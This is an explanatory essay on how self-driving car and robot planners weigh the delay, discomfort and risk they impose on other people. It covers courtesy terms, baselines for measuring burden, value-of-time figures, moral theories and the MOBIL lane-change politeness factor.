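# How robots and self-driving vehicles should weigh costs to others

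## How a robot or car makes a decision that affects others

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and warehouse machines move among people and each other. When one of them merges, yields or crosses a corridor, it gains something for itself or its passengers, usually time, but makes somebody else brake, wait, step aside or run a slightly higher risk of a collision. Human drivers handle these conflicts mostly by habit, while a machine's software uses a formula to compare possible movements. The people who build the machine either give other people's lost time a weight in that formula or leave it out, which usually amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Roboticists, game theorists and philosophers have used different methods to study how to choose that weight.

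### Candidates, forecasts and scores

A robot or self-driving car uses software called a *planner* to compare possible movements and pick one. The planner generates a set of candidate movements, predicts what other road users will do over the next few seconds, scores each candidate, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of that plan. The planner then repeats the process with new information, so it can correct a mistaken forecast a moment later.

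*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-changing planner of this kind. Its generator picks target positions in the car's own lane and the neighbouring ones, fits smooth curves through them and pairs the curves with several target speeds. A separate neural network forecasts a handful of possible paths for each nearby vehicle and gives each path a probability. *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a planner from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, plans three seconds ahead. A neural network proposes three movements, and a search program tries small changes of acceleration and steering around each, with 200 rounds of search per proposal. The forecast of where everyone else will be depends on the car's own proposed movement, so it can differ between proposals.

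The score comes from the *cost function*, the formula by which a planner rates each possible movement, where lower is better. In a common form it adds up the cost of every step in the plan:

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

Here c₁ is the cost at the first step and N is the number of steps. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) used costs for safety, speed, comfort and distance from the goal, and each plan in its simulations had ten steps of 0.1 seconds. Other designers score plans by reward and choose the highest, which is equivalent because the reward is the cost with its sign reversed.

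Factors left out of the scoring formula don't affect the score. Yu and colleagues deliberately use a short formula with two penalties, one for the predicted chance that another road user will occupy the space the car is about to take, and one for departing from the proposed movement. The planner scores each plan by its worst moment. Neither penalty counts the delay to a driver who brakes in good time. Any allowance for that delay would have to come from the network that proposes movements, which learned from recorded traffic.

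### The left turn as a game

A *joint action* is a combination of movements by two or more parties, where the result for each party depends on what all of them do. A standard example is an unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Suppose a self-driving car can turn now or wait, and the oncoming driver can keep speed or brake. The table gives invented delays in seconds, with the car's delay listed before the driver's.

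| | Driver keeps speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car turns | crash | 0 s, 6 s |
| Car waits | 4 s, 0 s | 7 s, 6 s |

A party's *best response* is the option with the lowest cost to that party, given what the other does. If the car turns, the driver's best response is to brake, since losing six seconds is better than crashing. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to keep speed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action in which every party is making its best response, so no party can do better by changing only its own action. This turn has two Nash equilibria, one in which the car turns and the driver brakes, and one in which the car waits and the driver keeps speed. In practice, the party that commits first often determines which one occurs. Once the car has visibly begun to turn, the oncoming driver has little choice but to brake.

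In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a self-driving car that minimized only its own costs turned at once and forced the human driver to brake. When the cost function also included a courtesy term, which penalized making the other driver worse off, the car waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had gone by.

Solving for a Nash equilibrium directly takes too much computation in moving traffic, so Distelzweig and colleagues approximate one by *iterative best response*. Each vehicle has a fixed list of candidate paths. The program goes through the vehicles one at a time and adjusts the weight of each path according to how well that path fares against everyone else's current weights, then repeats the exercise for a fixed number of rounds:

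new weight = old weight × e^(confidence × reward)

The reward includes distance from other vehicles, progress and comfort. The program treats confidence as a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as the other vehicle moves. Confidence rises when that vehicle behaves as the game predicted and falls when the original forecast was more accurate. When confidence is low, the weights hardly change and the car falls back on more cautious planning. In simulated lane changes that required a lot of interaction, the method improved on earlier planners by 11%.

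Many left turns across a city can create a *social dilemma*, though a single one doesn't. In a social dilemma, each party does better for itself by making one choice whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off when everyone makes it. Suppose every car is the turning car in half of its encounters and the oncoming car in the other half, and oncoming cars always brake for one that has begun to turn. If all turning cars wait, each car loses 4 seconds when turning and none when oncoming, an average of 2 seconds per encounter. If they all push in, each car loses nothing when turning and 6 seconds when oncoming, an average of 3. But each car still saves 4 seconds on every turn by pushing in, whatever the others do.

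### Why better prediction makes a planner pushier

Merging shows the effect of prediction most clearly. A self-driving car has to move into a lane where a person is driving, and it has three options. The numbers in this example are also invented.

| Option | Delay to the car | Delay to the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0 s | 5 s |
| Merge into a larger gap | 3 s | 1 s |
| Wait | 7 s | 0 s |

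A planner that treats the human driver's path as fixed forecasts that the driver will hold speed. It predicts a crash if the car cuts in, so it chooses the larger gap at 3 seconds. With a better model of people, the same planner can predict that the driver will brake. It then forecasts no crash and no penalty to the car for cutting in, so it cuts in. The cost function is the same in both cases, and it never included the driver's 5-second delay. The first planner avoided imposing that delay only because it failed to predict that the driver would brake.

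According to Sun and colleagues, planners that predict people's movements and then stay out of their way tend to be too timid. A selfish cost function causes little trouble in these planners because the car keeps clear of where it expects people to go. Planners that model how people will react to the car cut drivers off and inch forward at intersections to go first. In the paper's model, the car predicts the human driver's response by minimising the driver's cost, so it can already compute the driver's cost under its own plan. A planner that counts only its own costs uses the driver's cost for prediction but ignores it when choosing what to do.

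Anca Dragan, a co-author of the courtesy paper, also worked on an earlier experiment, reported in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). The researchers modelled the human driver as someone who plans well for their own goals, and estimated those goals from human driving. Their car merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other car would go first. The researchers had not programmed these behaviours, or any signals, by hand. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car also inched forward at an intersection to find out whether it could get through.

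Assertive driving is not wrong in itself. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this line of work, describes the resulting behaviour as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". That is the researchers' judgement of their own method, and it is compatible with the worry that the car ignores its effects on others. A car that claims its turn may or may not save its passengers more time than others lose, and a cost function with no term for the others cannot distinguish the two cases.

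There is less evidence from real roads than from simulations. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis now go round a stopped delivery truck even when that means crossing a double line. It also included a second-hand account of one rolling through a stop. Waymo confirmed that it had made its cars more assertive. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), product director Chris Ludwick explained that robotaxis that drive too passively can disrupt traffic. Because Waymo made the change deliberately, and partly for other people's convenience, the episode is weak evidence that better prediction alone makes cars aggressive.

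Too much caution can also hurt people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway after a routing error and stopped in the right lane because the company had not cleared it for freeway driving. Four vehicles got around it, but after a little over two minutes a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In the merge table, it is only an assumption that "Wait" has no downside for the human driver.

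### Ordinary driving and the trolley problem

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that crash dilemmas have dominated both public and academic debate about self-driving cars. The usual model is the *trolley case*, named after a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the car version, a collision is unavoidable, the car can still choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each choice is certain.

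Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford, argued in 2018 that cases where a car must choose whom to harm deserve far less attention, and ordinary driving far more. One of his four objections is that the conditions these cases require may not occur together. If a car's systems have failed so badly that it must hit someone, they have probably failed too badly for it to choose whom, a point he repeats in an interview, Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*. A working car that meets a pedestrian at low speed may have a choice, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the harms would not be equal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there may be no time to choose. Himmelreich presents this as a worry that depends on engineering facts, not as proof that such cases are impossible.

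Another objection is that trolley cases suit a machine that applies an explicit principle at the moment of decision, whereas much driving software learns its behaviour from examples. A verdict on a trolley case does not help decide which kind of machine to build. The cases may also provide poor evidence, because people's intuitions about strange and simplified situations may be unreliable, a verdict on one case may not apply to the next, and real cars never act with certainty about the outcome.

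Himmelreich's remaining objection is that trolley cases are about what each person thinks is right, which is the wrong kind of answer when reasonable people will go on disagreeing. A society that has to live with one set of cars needs a fair way to settle on a rule despite that disagreement, and he regards this as a job for politics. The objection applies to merging as much as to crashes, and it is probably the most durable of the four, since no advance in engineering removes it.

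*The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, in Smithsonian magazine, focuses on crosswalks, turns and intersections. Human drivers know roughly what "slow down" means near a crosswalk with poor visibility, but an engineer has to specify it. Because one company's software governs every car that runs it, those specifications affect far more people than one driver's habits do. As the article puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept traffic at walking pace, so every choice of speed trades safety against mobility. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid such choices, and it could copy their biases too. The article cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and the black pedestrians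 waited a third longer.

The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often at a stop sign or a red light. When the Waymo's own behaviour may have contributed to a crash, the problem was almost always too much caution.

Rare events are not necessarily negligible, which gives critics a good reply to the engineers who often dismiss trolley cases by saying they never happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* starts from an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is assumed, so the calculation doesn't establish how often trolley cases occur. At the same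 rate, there would be about 0.02 expected cases in the more than 270 million fully autonomous miles Waymo reports through June 2026, so a record with no trolley cases proves little. Himmelreich does not rely on rarity, because he accepts that rare dilemmas will occur in the long run and that the software will do something when they do.

The same post argues that trolley cases are more common than they sound, and gives the example of a driver on an icy road who ran over a rabbit because braking might have caused a fatal skid. But that driver was weighing a near-certain small harm against a chance of a large one, whereas the outcomes in the original trolley cases are certain. If the term covers cases like the driver's, it covers risk management, which is where Himmelreich wanted the discussion to start. An unavoidable crash then involves an extreme version of the trade-off in a tight merge,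 so a designer who can justify the ordinary trade-offs has made a start, but only a start, on justifying the extreme one.

### Five moral views

A political settlement has to be acceptable to people with different moral views. Five such views are relevant to how a planner should treat others.

- Utilitarians hold that the right option is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A large enough gain to some can therefore justify a loss to others.
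- Those who give priority to the worst-off hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The extreme version is *maximin*, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad.
- Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. They may accept a somewhat lower total for the sake of a more even distribution.
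- Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if any set of rules permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In the usual version they compare objections person by person, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one large complaint.
- Defenders of rights-based or duty-based ethics hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best total. What matters to them includes who has the right of way, who consented to a risk and whether one person is using another as a mere means.

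In the merge example, if only lost seconds matter, utilitarians, followers of maximin and egalitarians all choose the larger gap. It has the lowest total loss (4 seconds, against 5 and 7), the smallest worst loss (3, against 5 and 7) and the smallest difference between the two parties. With other numbers, they can disagree. Suppose a car would delay ten drivers by 1 second each if it merged now, but would lose 7 seconds itself if it waited. A utilitarian would have the car wait, because 7 seconds is less than the drivers' total of 10. A follower of maximin would have it merge, because no driver would lose more than a second.

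## Measuring the burden on others

Before a planner can weigh the *burden* that its choice puts on other people, someone has to say how large that burden is. This takes a common unit, so that the planner can compare five seconds of delay with a hard brake or a slightly higher chance of a crash. It also takes a *baseline*, the situation against which the planner measures the burden. A driver who "loses five seconds" when a car merges has lost them compared with some other situation, and it is not obvious which situation to use.

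### One scale for delay, discomfort and danger

Any cost function that adds penalties together sets exchange rates between them. If a hard brake adds as much to the score as two seconds of delay, the designer has treated the two as equally bad, intentionally or not. Transport economists set such rates openly, using money as the common scale.

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) asks applicants for road and rail grants to do this. Its training slides, USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), work through an imaginary project to separate a road from a railway crossing. Trains hold up 1,000 cars a day for an average of two minutes, each car carries 1.52 people, and an hour of one person's time is worth $21.80. The lost time in a year comes to

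(2/60) × 1,000 × $21.80 × 1.52 × 365 = $403,155

In the same example, seven people have died at the crossing in ten years. In the slides, 0.7 deaths a year multiplied by $13.7 million, the *value of a statistical life*, comes to $9.59 million a year, almost 24 times the value of the time.

The value of a statistical life scales up what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, and is not the price of saving a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has grown with prices and real incomes.

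At USDOT's value of $21.80 an hour, a second of one person's time is worth about 0.6 cents, so the 5-second delay to the driver in the merge example is worth about 3 cents. At $13.7 million per statistical life, 3 cents is also the value of avoiding a 2.2 in a billion chance of death. A planner that used these values would not merge three seconds sooner if doing so raised the chance of killing someone by more than about 1.3 in a billion. USDOT sets these values for judging roads and bridges, so a designer would need a reason to use them for lane changes, but anyone judging the planner from outside can at least look them up. The designer also has to decide whose risk to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), for instance, tests a planner that can score risk to itself, to others or to everyone together.

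Discomfort is harder to put a dollar value on. USDOT has values for more comfortable footpaths, cycle routes and transit vehicles, but these are very different from the value of not making a stranger brake. Engineers often use physical measures instead, such as *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. But smoother motion does not always feel better to the people nearby. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), one method of steering a robot around a pedestrian reduced the robot's jerk by nearly two thirds, yet participants reported no significant improvement on any of seven subjective scales. The researchers suggest that smoothness may not be enough unless pedestrians can also tell what the robot is about to do.

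The arithmetic of a physical measure matters too. Hu, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, a planner for teams of robots among pedestrians, compare a person's predicted movement with their predicted movement under a fixed reference plan for the robots:

burden = a × (average squared change in velocity) + b × (average squared change in acceleration)

The designer chooses a and b. Suppose one plan slows a pedestrian by 1 m/s for one second, and another slows them by 0.5 m/s for two seconds. Both set the pedestrian back one metre, but the velocity part of the burden is twice as large for the sharper slowdown. That seems a reasonable measure of disruption, but squaring also removes the sign, so a plan counts as a burden even if it lets the pedestrian walk faster than they would under the reference plan.

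### Whose time, and at what price

Official values of time depend on what people earn. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) uses a percentage of earnings, based on median household income. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists its value for personal travel as $16.45 an hour, beside the federal $21.80. The California figure is almost exactly half the state's average wage. Part of the gap between the state and federal figures arises because California's is in 2021 dollars and the federal one is in 2024 dollars. Federal guidance also doubles the value of time that transit passengers spend waiting, according to the same Caltrans comparison. If a person whom a robot stops in a corridor also counts as waiting, each second of their wait is worth twice as much as a second spent moving.

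The campaign group Transportation for America (2022) objects that scaling time to household income makes a wealthy person's saved minute count for more than a minimum-wage worker's. This overstates American practice for ordinary local trips. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance for the Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (1997) replaced separate methods for each mode of transport with a consistent set of values, and the crossing example applies $21.80 to everyone. But values can vary with income, as in Britain, where the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* describes a data book with separate tables of time values by income band.

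A planner that used such bands would treat people very differently. In the merge example, cutting in delays the other driver by 5 seconds, while taking the larger gap delays the car by 3 seconds and the other driver by 1. Suppose the car's passenger has a time value of $60 an hour and the other driver $12. Cutting in then costs 1.7 cents in total and the larger gap costs 5.3 cents, so the car cuts in. With equal time values, it would take the larger gap. Economists can defend income-based values for a toll road, where those who gain most from saved time pay for it, but a driver who brakes for a merging car receives no payment.

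The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice an adult's. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) about dropping the doubled value cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's comment that the proposal had "no sound rationale". If a designer uses the same value for every life, they avoid this dispute, and the car doesn't have to estimate ages from camera images.

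Behind these disputes is an old difficulty about comparing welfare between persons. Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Software that learns people's costs from their behaviour runs into this directly. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, estimate a driver's cost function from sessions in a driving simulator by assuming that

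probability of a movement ∝ e^(−cost)

The method can show how a driver trades speed against comfort, but not how much that driver's costs matter compared with someone else's. If all of a driver's costs double, the formula describes a person who picks the lowest-cost movement more consistently, not one who minds delay twice as much. A planner that used these learned costs without adjusting them would give more weight to a consistent driver than to an erratic one.

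One option is to stop trying to measure inner welfare. T. M. Scanlon argued in "Preference and Urgency" (1975) that the strength of a person's preference does not determine the strength of their claim on others. Someone might give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that does not give him a stronger claim to help with the monument than to help with food. On this view, a planner can give every person's time equal weight, with exceptions for needs that anyone would recognise, such as an ambulance's. Because this is a rule about fair treatment, the fact that some drivers are in more of a hurry than others is not an objection to it.

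Very short delays are harder to value, because some studies suggest that small savings of time are worth less per minute than large ones. *Issues to Consider* notes this, and the Department for Transport's *Understanding and valuing the impacts of transport investment* gives the question its own heading. A 5-second delay can matter even though a driver can do nothing useful with five extra seconds, because it sometimes means missing a green light. If it has a 1 in 12 chance of delaying the driver by a minute, the average loss is still five seconds. A million such merges a day by one company's cars would delay other drivers by a total of almost 1,400 hours, worth about $30,000 at the federal rate. A utilitarian would count the full $30,000 against the company's rule, whereas a contractualist would consider a great many separate complaints of 3 cents each.

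### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues measure burden as the increase in the other driver's cost over a baseline. Their *courtesy term* is

courtesy = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the baseline)

and the planner minimises

total = car's own cost + λ × courtesy

where λ is the weight on others, any number from zero upwards. The "max(0, …)" puts a floor under the term. The car pays a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than in the baseline, but earns nothing for leaving the driver better off. The researchers try three baselines.

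- With the *robot absent*, the driver does as well as they could if the car were not on the road.
- With the *robot fully helpful*, the driver does as well as they could if the car did everything in its power to help them.
- With the *robot keeping its course*, the driver does as well as they could if the car went on doing what it was doing a moment ago, such as holding its speed.

In the merge example, the driver loses no time if the car is absent. Now suppose the car is already edging towards the lane, so keeping its course would delay the driver by 3 seconds. With λ = 1, the totals are as follows.

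| Option | Car's delay | Driver's delay | Total, robot absent | Total, robot keeping its course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0 s | 5 s | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Merge into a larger gap | 3 s | 1 s | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Wait | 7 s | 0 s | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

Taking the larger gap comes out better when we compare the burden on others with what would happen if the robot were absent, but cutting in comes out better when we compare it with what would happen if the robot kept its course. Each option takes the same time in both comparisons.

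The floor at zero changes the result. Without it, the totals in the last column would be 2, 1 and 4, and the larger gap would still win, because subtracting the same 3 seconds from every option does not change their order. With the floor, the 2 seconds by which the larger gap leaves the driver better off than the baseline count as zero, so that option loses its advantage.

Of the three baselines, only the robot keeping its course regularly makes the courtesy term behave differently from a plain sum of the car's cost and the driver's. No plan can leave the driver better off than a fully helpful robot would, so against that baseline the floor never applies and the car chooses exactly as it would with the plain sum. The same holds for the absent robot, except where the car's presence can help the driver. Sun and colleagues say they avoided adding the driver's whole cost because the car would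 then be penalized for costs it had not caused, and might become too cautious. But a cost that the driver would bear whatever the car did raises the score of every plan equally, so it can't make the car more cautious.

### Simulated and recorded drivers

The simulations, which used a model road at one-tenth scale, fit this analysis. In the lane changes, the simulated human driver wanted only to keep their speed, so all three baselines were the same, as they were in the left turn described in the previous section, and the researchers varied λ. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s (about 31 km/h at full size), a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the driver brake. As λ rose, the car left more space, until the driver did not have to brake. When both started at 0.9 m/s, a selfish car sped up and cut in, while a courteous one slowed down and merged behind the driver.

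The choice of baseline changed the car's behavior when a human driver wanted to turn right and the robot car was approaching from the left, going straight. The driver could turn at once if the robot were absent, or if it were fully helpful and gave way, but would have to slow down if it kept its course. When the planner used the keep-course baseline, the car went first, because holding its speed put no extra burden on the driver compared with that baseline. With either of the other baselines, the car braked and let the driver go.

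In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to use the oncoming driver's lane to get past. A selfish car pulled out and made the driver brake, while a courteous one waited. The researchers then added a vehicle behind the car, set the car to be courteous only to the human driver, and used the fully helpful baseline. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the driver had passed. Sun and colleagues say this may not be practical on a real road.

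To find out whether people drive courteously, the researchers took 153 left lane changes from video recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They used 100 to learn two cost functions and kept 53 for testing. The learning method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. One cost function had features for speed, comfort, safety and distance to the target lane, and the other added the courtesy term. On the test cases, the version with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. The paper shows the improvement in graphs but doesn't state its average size.

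This is fair evidence that drivers leave more room than the selfish model predicts, but weaker evidence about why. A driver may leave a gap to avoid a rear-end collision, and the selfish model's simple penalty for being near other cars may not capture that concern well. If the baselines coincide in recorded lane changes as they did in the simulated ones, we also can't tell from the test which of them drivers use, if any.

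The learned weights are another reason to be careful about units. When the researchers added the courtesy term, the weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk rose from 580 to 67,000. The ratio of the jerk weight to the speed weight therefore rose by a factor of about 12,000, although the recordings were the same. Weights that reproduce driving well may not show what trade-offs drivers would accept.

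### What each baseline assumes people are owed

Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm. On the *counterfactual* account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Measuring a robot's burden against what would have happened without the robot does the same, but "without the robot" is ambiguous. If the passenger had not taken a self-driving car, they might have driven themselves and merged at the same spot. Imagining no car at all also removes the passenger's journey, which treats the other driver as having a prior claim to the road.

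The passenger could make the same complaint in reverse, since without the other driver the car could have merged at once. Ronald Coase made this point about neighbours and factories in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), where he argued that sparing one party harms the other. With λ = 1 and an absent-robot baseline, the car treats the two alike because it picks the option with the smallest total delay. A utilitarian would be content with that and would not need a baseline.

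If burdens are measured against a baseline in which the vehicle is fully helpful, every failure to help counts as a burden. In Ben Bradley's well-known example from "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. Similarly, a car that doesn't stop to open a gap for somebody has not obviously done anything to them. Many defenders of rights-based ethics hold that the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to help, whereas utilitarians see no difference in principle. Treating help as an entitlement can also burden a third party, such as the vehicle that the simulated car blocked.

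A keep-course baseline has the opposite fault, because it takes whatever the car is doing as the standard, even when the car is driving badly. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) discusses an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Similarly, a car that has pushed halfway into a lane can treat part of the other driver's delay as already settled and count only the rest. Replanning could make this worse, because the baseline is whatever the car did one time step earlier, and each time step in the simulations was a tenth of a second.

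Nozick's example suggests measuring burden against what the car was supposed to do, which right-of-way rules often determine. Traffic already in a lane usually has priority over a car entering it, so all the time the driver loses in the merge example counts as a burden, and the totals are 5, 4 and 7. Through traffic usually has priority over someone turning onto its road, so the car in the right-turn simulation imposes no burden by going first. A right-of-way baseline gives the same result as assuming the robot is absent in the merge, and the same result as assuming it keeps its course in the right turn. None of the paper's three baselines gives both results.

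Some rules make poor baselines. Ozkan and Ma measure courtesy by how far the speed of the driver behind the car falls below the speed limit, assuming that drivers would travel at the limit on a clear road. But a speed limit is a maximum, and nobody is owed it in heavy traffic. The measure also registers a burden when the driver behind would rather go slower. Corridors and shopping centres mostly have no formal right of way, so a robot's designer would have to decide who goes first before measuring anything. Basing the baseline on rules is also circular if its purpose is to discover what people are owed, because setting the baseline requires already knowing that. The approach does make the assumption about entitlement explicit, so people can dispute it.

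### Whether loss aversion justifies the floor

Sun and colleagues defend the floor at zero with *prospect theory*, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They treat the baseline as the reference point and conclude that the car should give more weight to avoiding extra inconvenience than to making the driver better off.

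Even if drivers do feel losses this way, the floor goes further than the psychology supports. The courtesy term sets g, the value of a second gained relative to a second lost, to zero. In the merge example, the larger gap leaves the driver 2 seconds better off than if the robot kept its course, so its total is 3 − 2g, while the total for cutting in is still 2. The larger gap therefore has the lower total whenever g is more than one half. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in "Advances in Prospect Theory" (1992) that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains in gambles over money, which makes g about 0.44. The totals are then nearly tied, at 2 for cutting in and 2.11 for the larger gap. If the car lost 2.8 seconds instead of 3 by taking the larger gap, loss aversion would favour that choice, but the courtesy term would still have the car cut in.

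Loss aversion should also apply to the passenger, who may be just as annoyed at losing time, but the courtesy term applies it only to the other driver. There may be good reasons for this, for instance that the other driver never agreed to share the road with a planner, but they are moral rather than psychological.

A person's reference point depends on what they expect, which isn't the same as what they are owed. Drivers in a city where everybody cuts in may hardly feel it as a loss. If felt loss determined what people were owed, a company could reduce its obligations by having its cars drive rudely until people got used to it. Scanlon's point about preferences applies here too, since a strong feeling of loss does not by itself create a strong claim. The feeling can still make a delay hurt more, and a utilitarian would count the extra distress. Loss aversion is therefore evidence about the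 size of a burden, but it doesn't settle where the baseline should be.

Someone who thinks that harming is worse than failing to help, but that helping still counts for something, could keep the baseline and set g between 0 and 1. The formula is the courtesy term when g = 0, and when g = 1 the baseline no longer affects the car's choice, so the car minimises a plain weighted sum.

### Burdens with more than one source

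The absent-robot baseline, which compares outcomes with and without the robot, is more demanding in traffic because a single car can delay many people who never come near it. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the *marginal social cost*, the extra delay across the whole system when one more vehicle adopts a given strategy. If a bottleneck lets through one car every two seconds, a car that joins the queue ahead of 20 others delays each of them by 2 seconds, a total of 40 seconds, without making anyone brake hard.

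*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) applies the idea to the choice of route. After simulating the traffic, the researchers remove one self-driving car, simulate it again, and charge that car for the difference:

burden = sum over all other vehicles of (travel time with the car − travel time without it)

This sum lets gains to some drivers cancel losses to others. If a car delays one driver by 30 seconds and saves ten drivers 3 seconds each, its total burden is zero. Applying the courtesy term to each driver separately and adding the results would give 30 seconds, because that term ignores gains. A utilitarian would prefer the sum that counts gains, while a contractualist would want a justification that could be given to the delayed driver.

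Measuring burden by removing one machine at a time can also give absurd results when several act together. Suppose two delivery robots standing side by side in a corridor make a pedestrian wait 4 seconds. If either robot alone would have blocked the way, removing one doesn't shorten the wait, so each robot's burden is zero and neither is responsible for the delay. If the pedestrian could have squeezed past one robot but not two, removing either would eliminate the wait, so each robot's burden is 4 seconds and the total is twice the actual delay.

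In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a deadly version of the first case, in which two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

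Hu and colleagues do something similar in software by comparing the plan for a whole team of robots with a reference plan for the team. Their prediction model also includes a separate term for the effect that two robots have only in combination. In simulated scenes with such an effect, the model predicted it with 24% less error than a similar-sized model that just added up each robot's separate influence. If the reference plan leaves the corridor clear, the team's burden is the 4 seconds that the pedestrian actually lost. This works when one operator runs both robots. If they belong to different companies, there may be no joint plan to score, and someone still has to decide how to divide the 4 seconds between them.

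## Setting the weight on other drivers' costs

After deciding how to measure a burden, a designer must choose the weight on other people's costs, such as the λ in the courtesy formula. A planner with a weight of 0 ignores those costs, one with a weight of 1 treats them like its own, and one with a weight of 2 would accept up to two seconds of delay to spare someone else one second.

Engineers usually set the weight in one of two ways. Traffic modellers use a *politeness factor*, which multiplies the acceleration other drivers lose. Roboticists use *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology that is expressed as an angle.

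### Politeness in lane changes

Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published the lane-change rule MOBIL in 2007, as a way to decide when drivers in a traffic simulation change lanes. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". For each possible change, the program compares how hard three vehicles accelerate now with how hard they would accelerate afterwards. They are the car itself, the *new follower* that would end up behind it, and the *old follower* that it would leave behind. The car changes lanes if

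own gain > p × (new follower's loss + old follower's loss) + threshold

The gains and losses are changes in acceleration, and p is the politeness factor. Typically, p is between 0 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2 m/s². The threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a tiny gain, even when nobody is behind them.

Suppose a car behind a slow truck could gain 0.8 m/s² of acceleration by changing lanes, but the new follower would lose 1.4 m/s². Leaving the old follower aside for now, a car with a politeness factor of p = 0.2 needs a gain of more than 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.2 = 0.48 m/s², so it changes lanes. At p = 0.5 it needs more than 0.9 m/s², so it stays. The decision changes at about p = 0.43.

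If the car's departure lets the old follower accelerate by an extra 0.4 m/s², the two followers' combined loss falls to 1.0 m/s². At p = 0.5, the car then needs a gain of only 0.7 m/s², so it changes lanes after all. MOBIL lets a benefit to one driver offset a loss to another because, unlike the courtesy term, it has no floor at zero.

A polite driver who counts benefits to others will also sometimes move over for a faster driver. Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, describe how a "pushy" driver can induce a slower driver ahead to change lanes. Suppose moving over would reduce the slower driver's acceleration by 0.1 m/s² and increase that of the driver behind by 1.0 m/s². At p = 0.5, the slower driver moves over because their own change of −0.1 exceeds the required −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. At p = 0.2, the change would have to exceed zero, so the slower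 driver stays in the lane.

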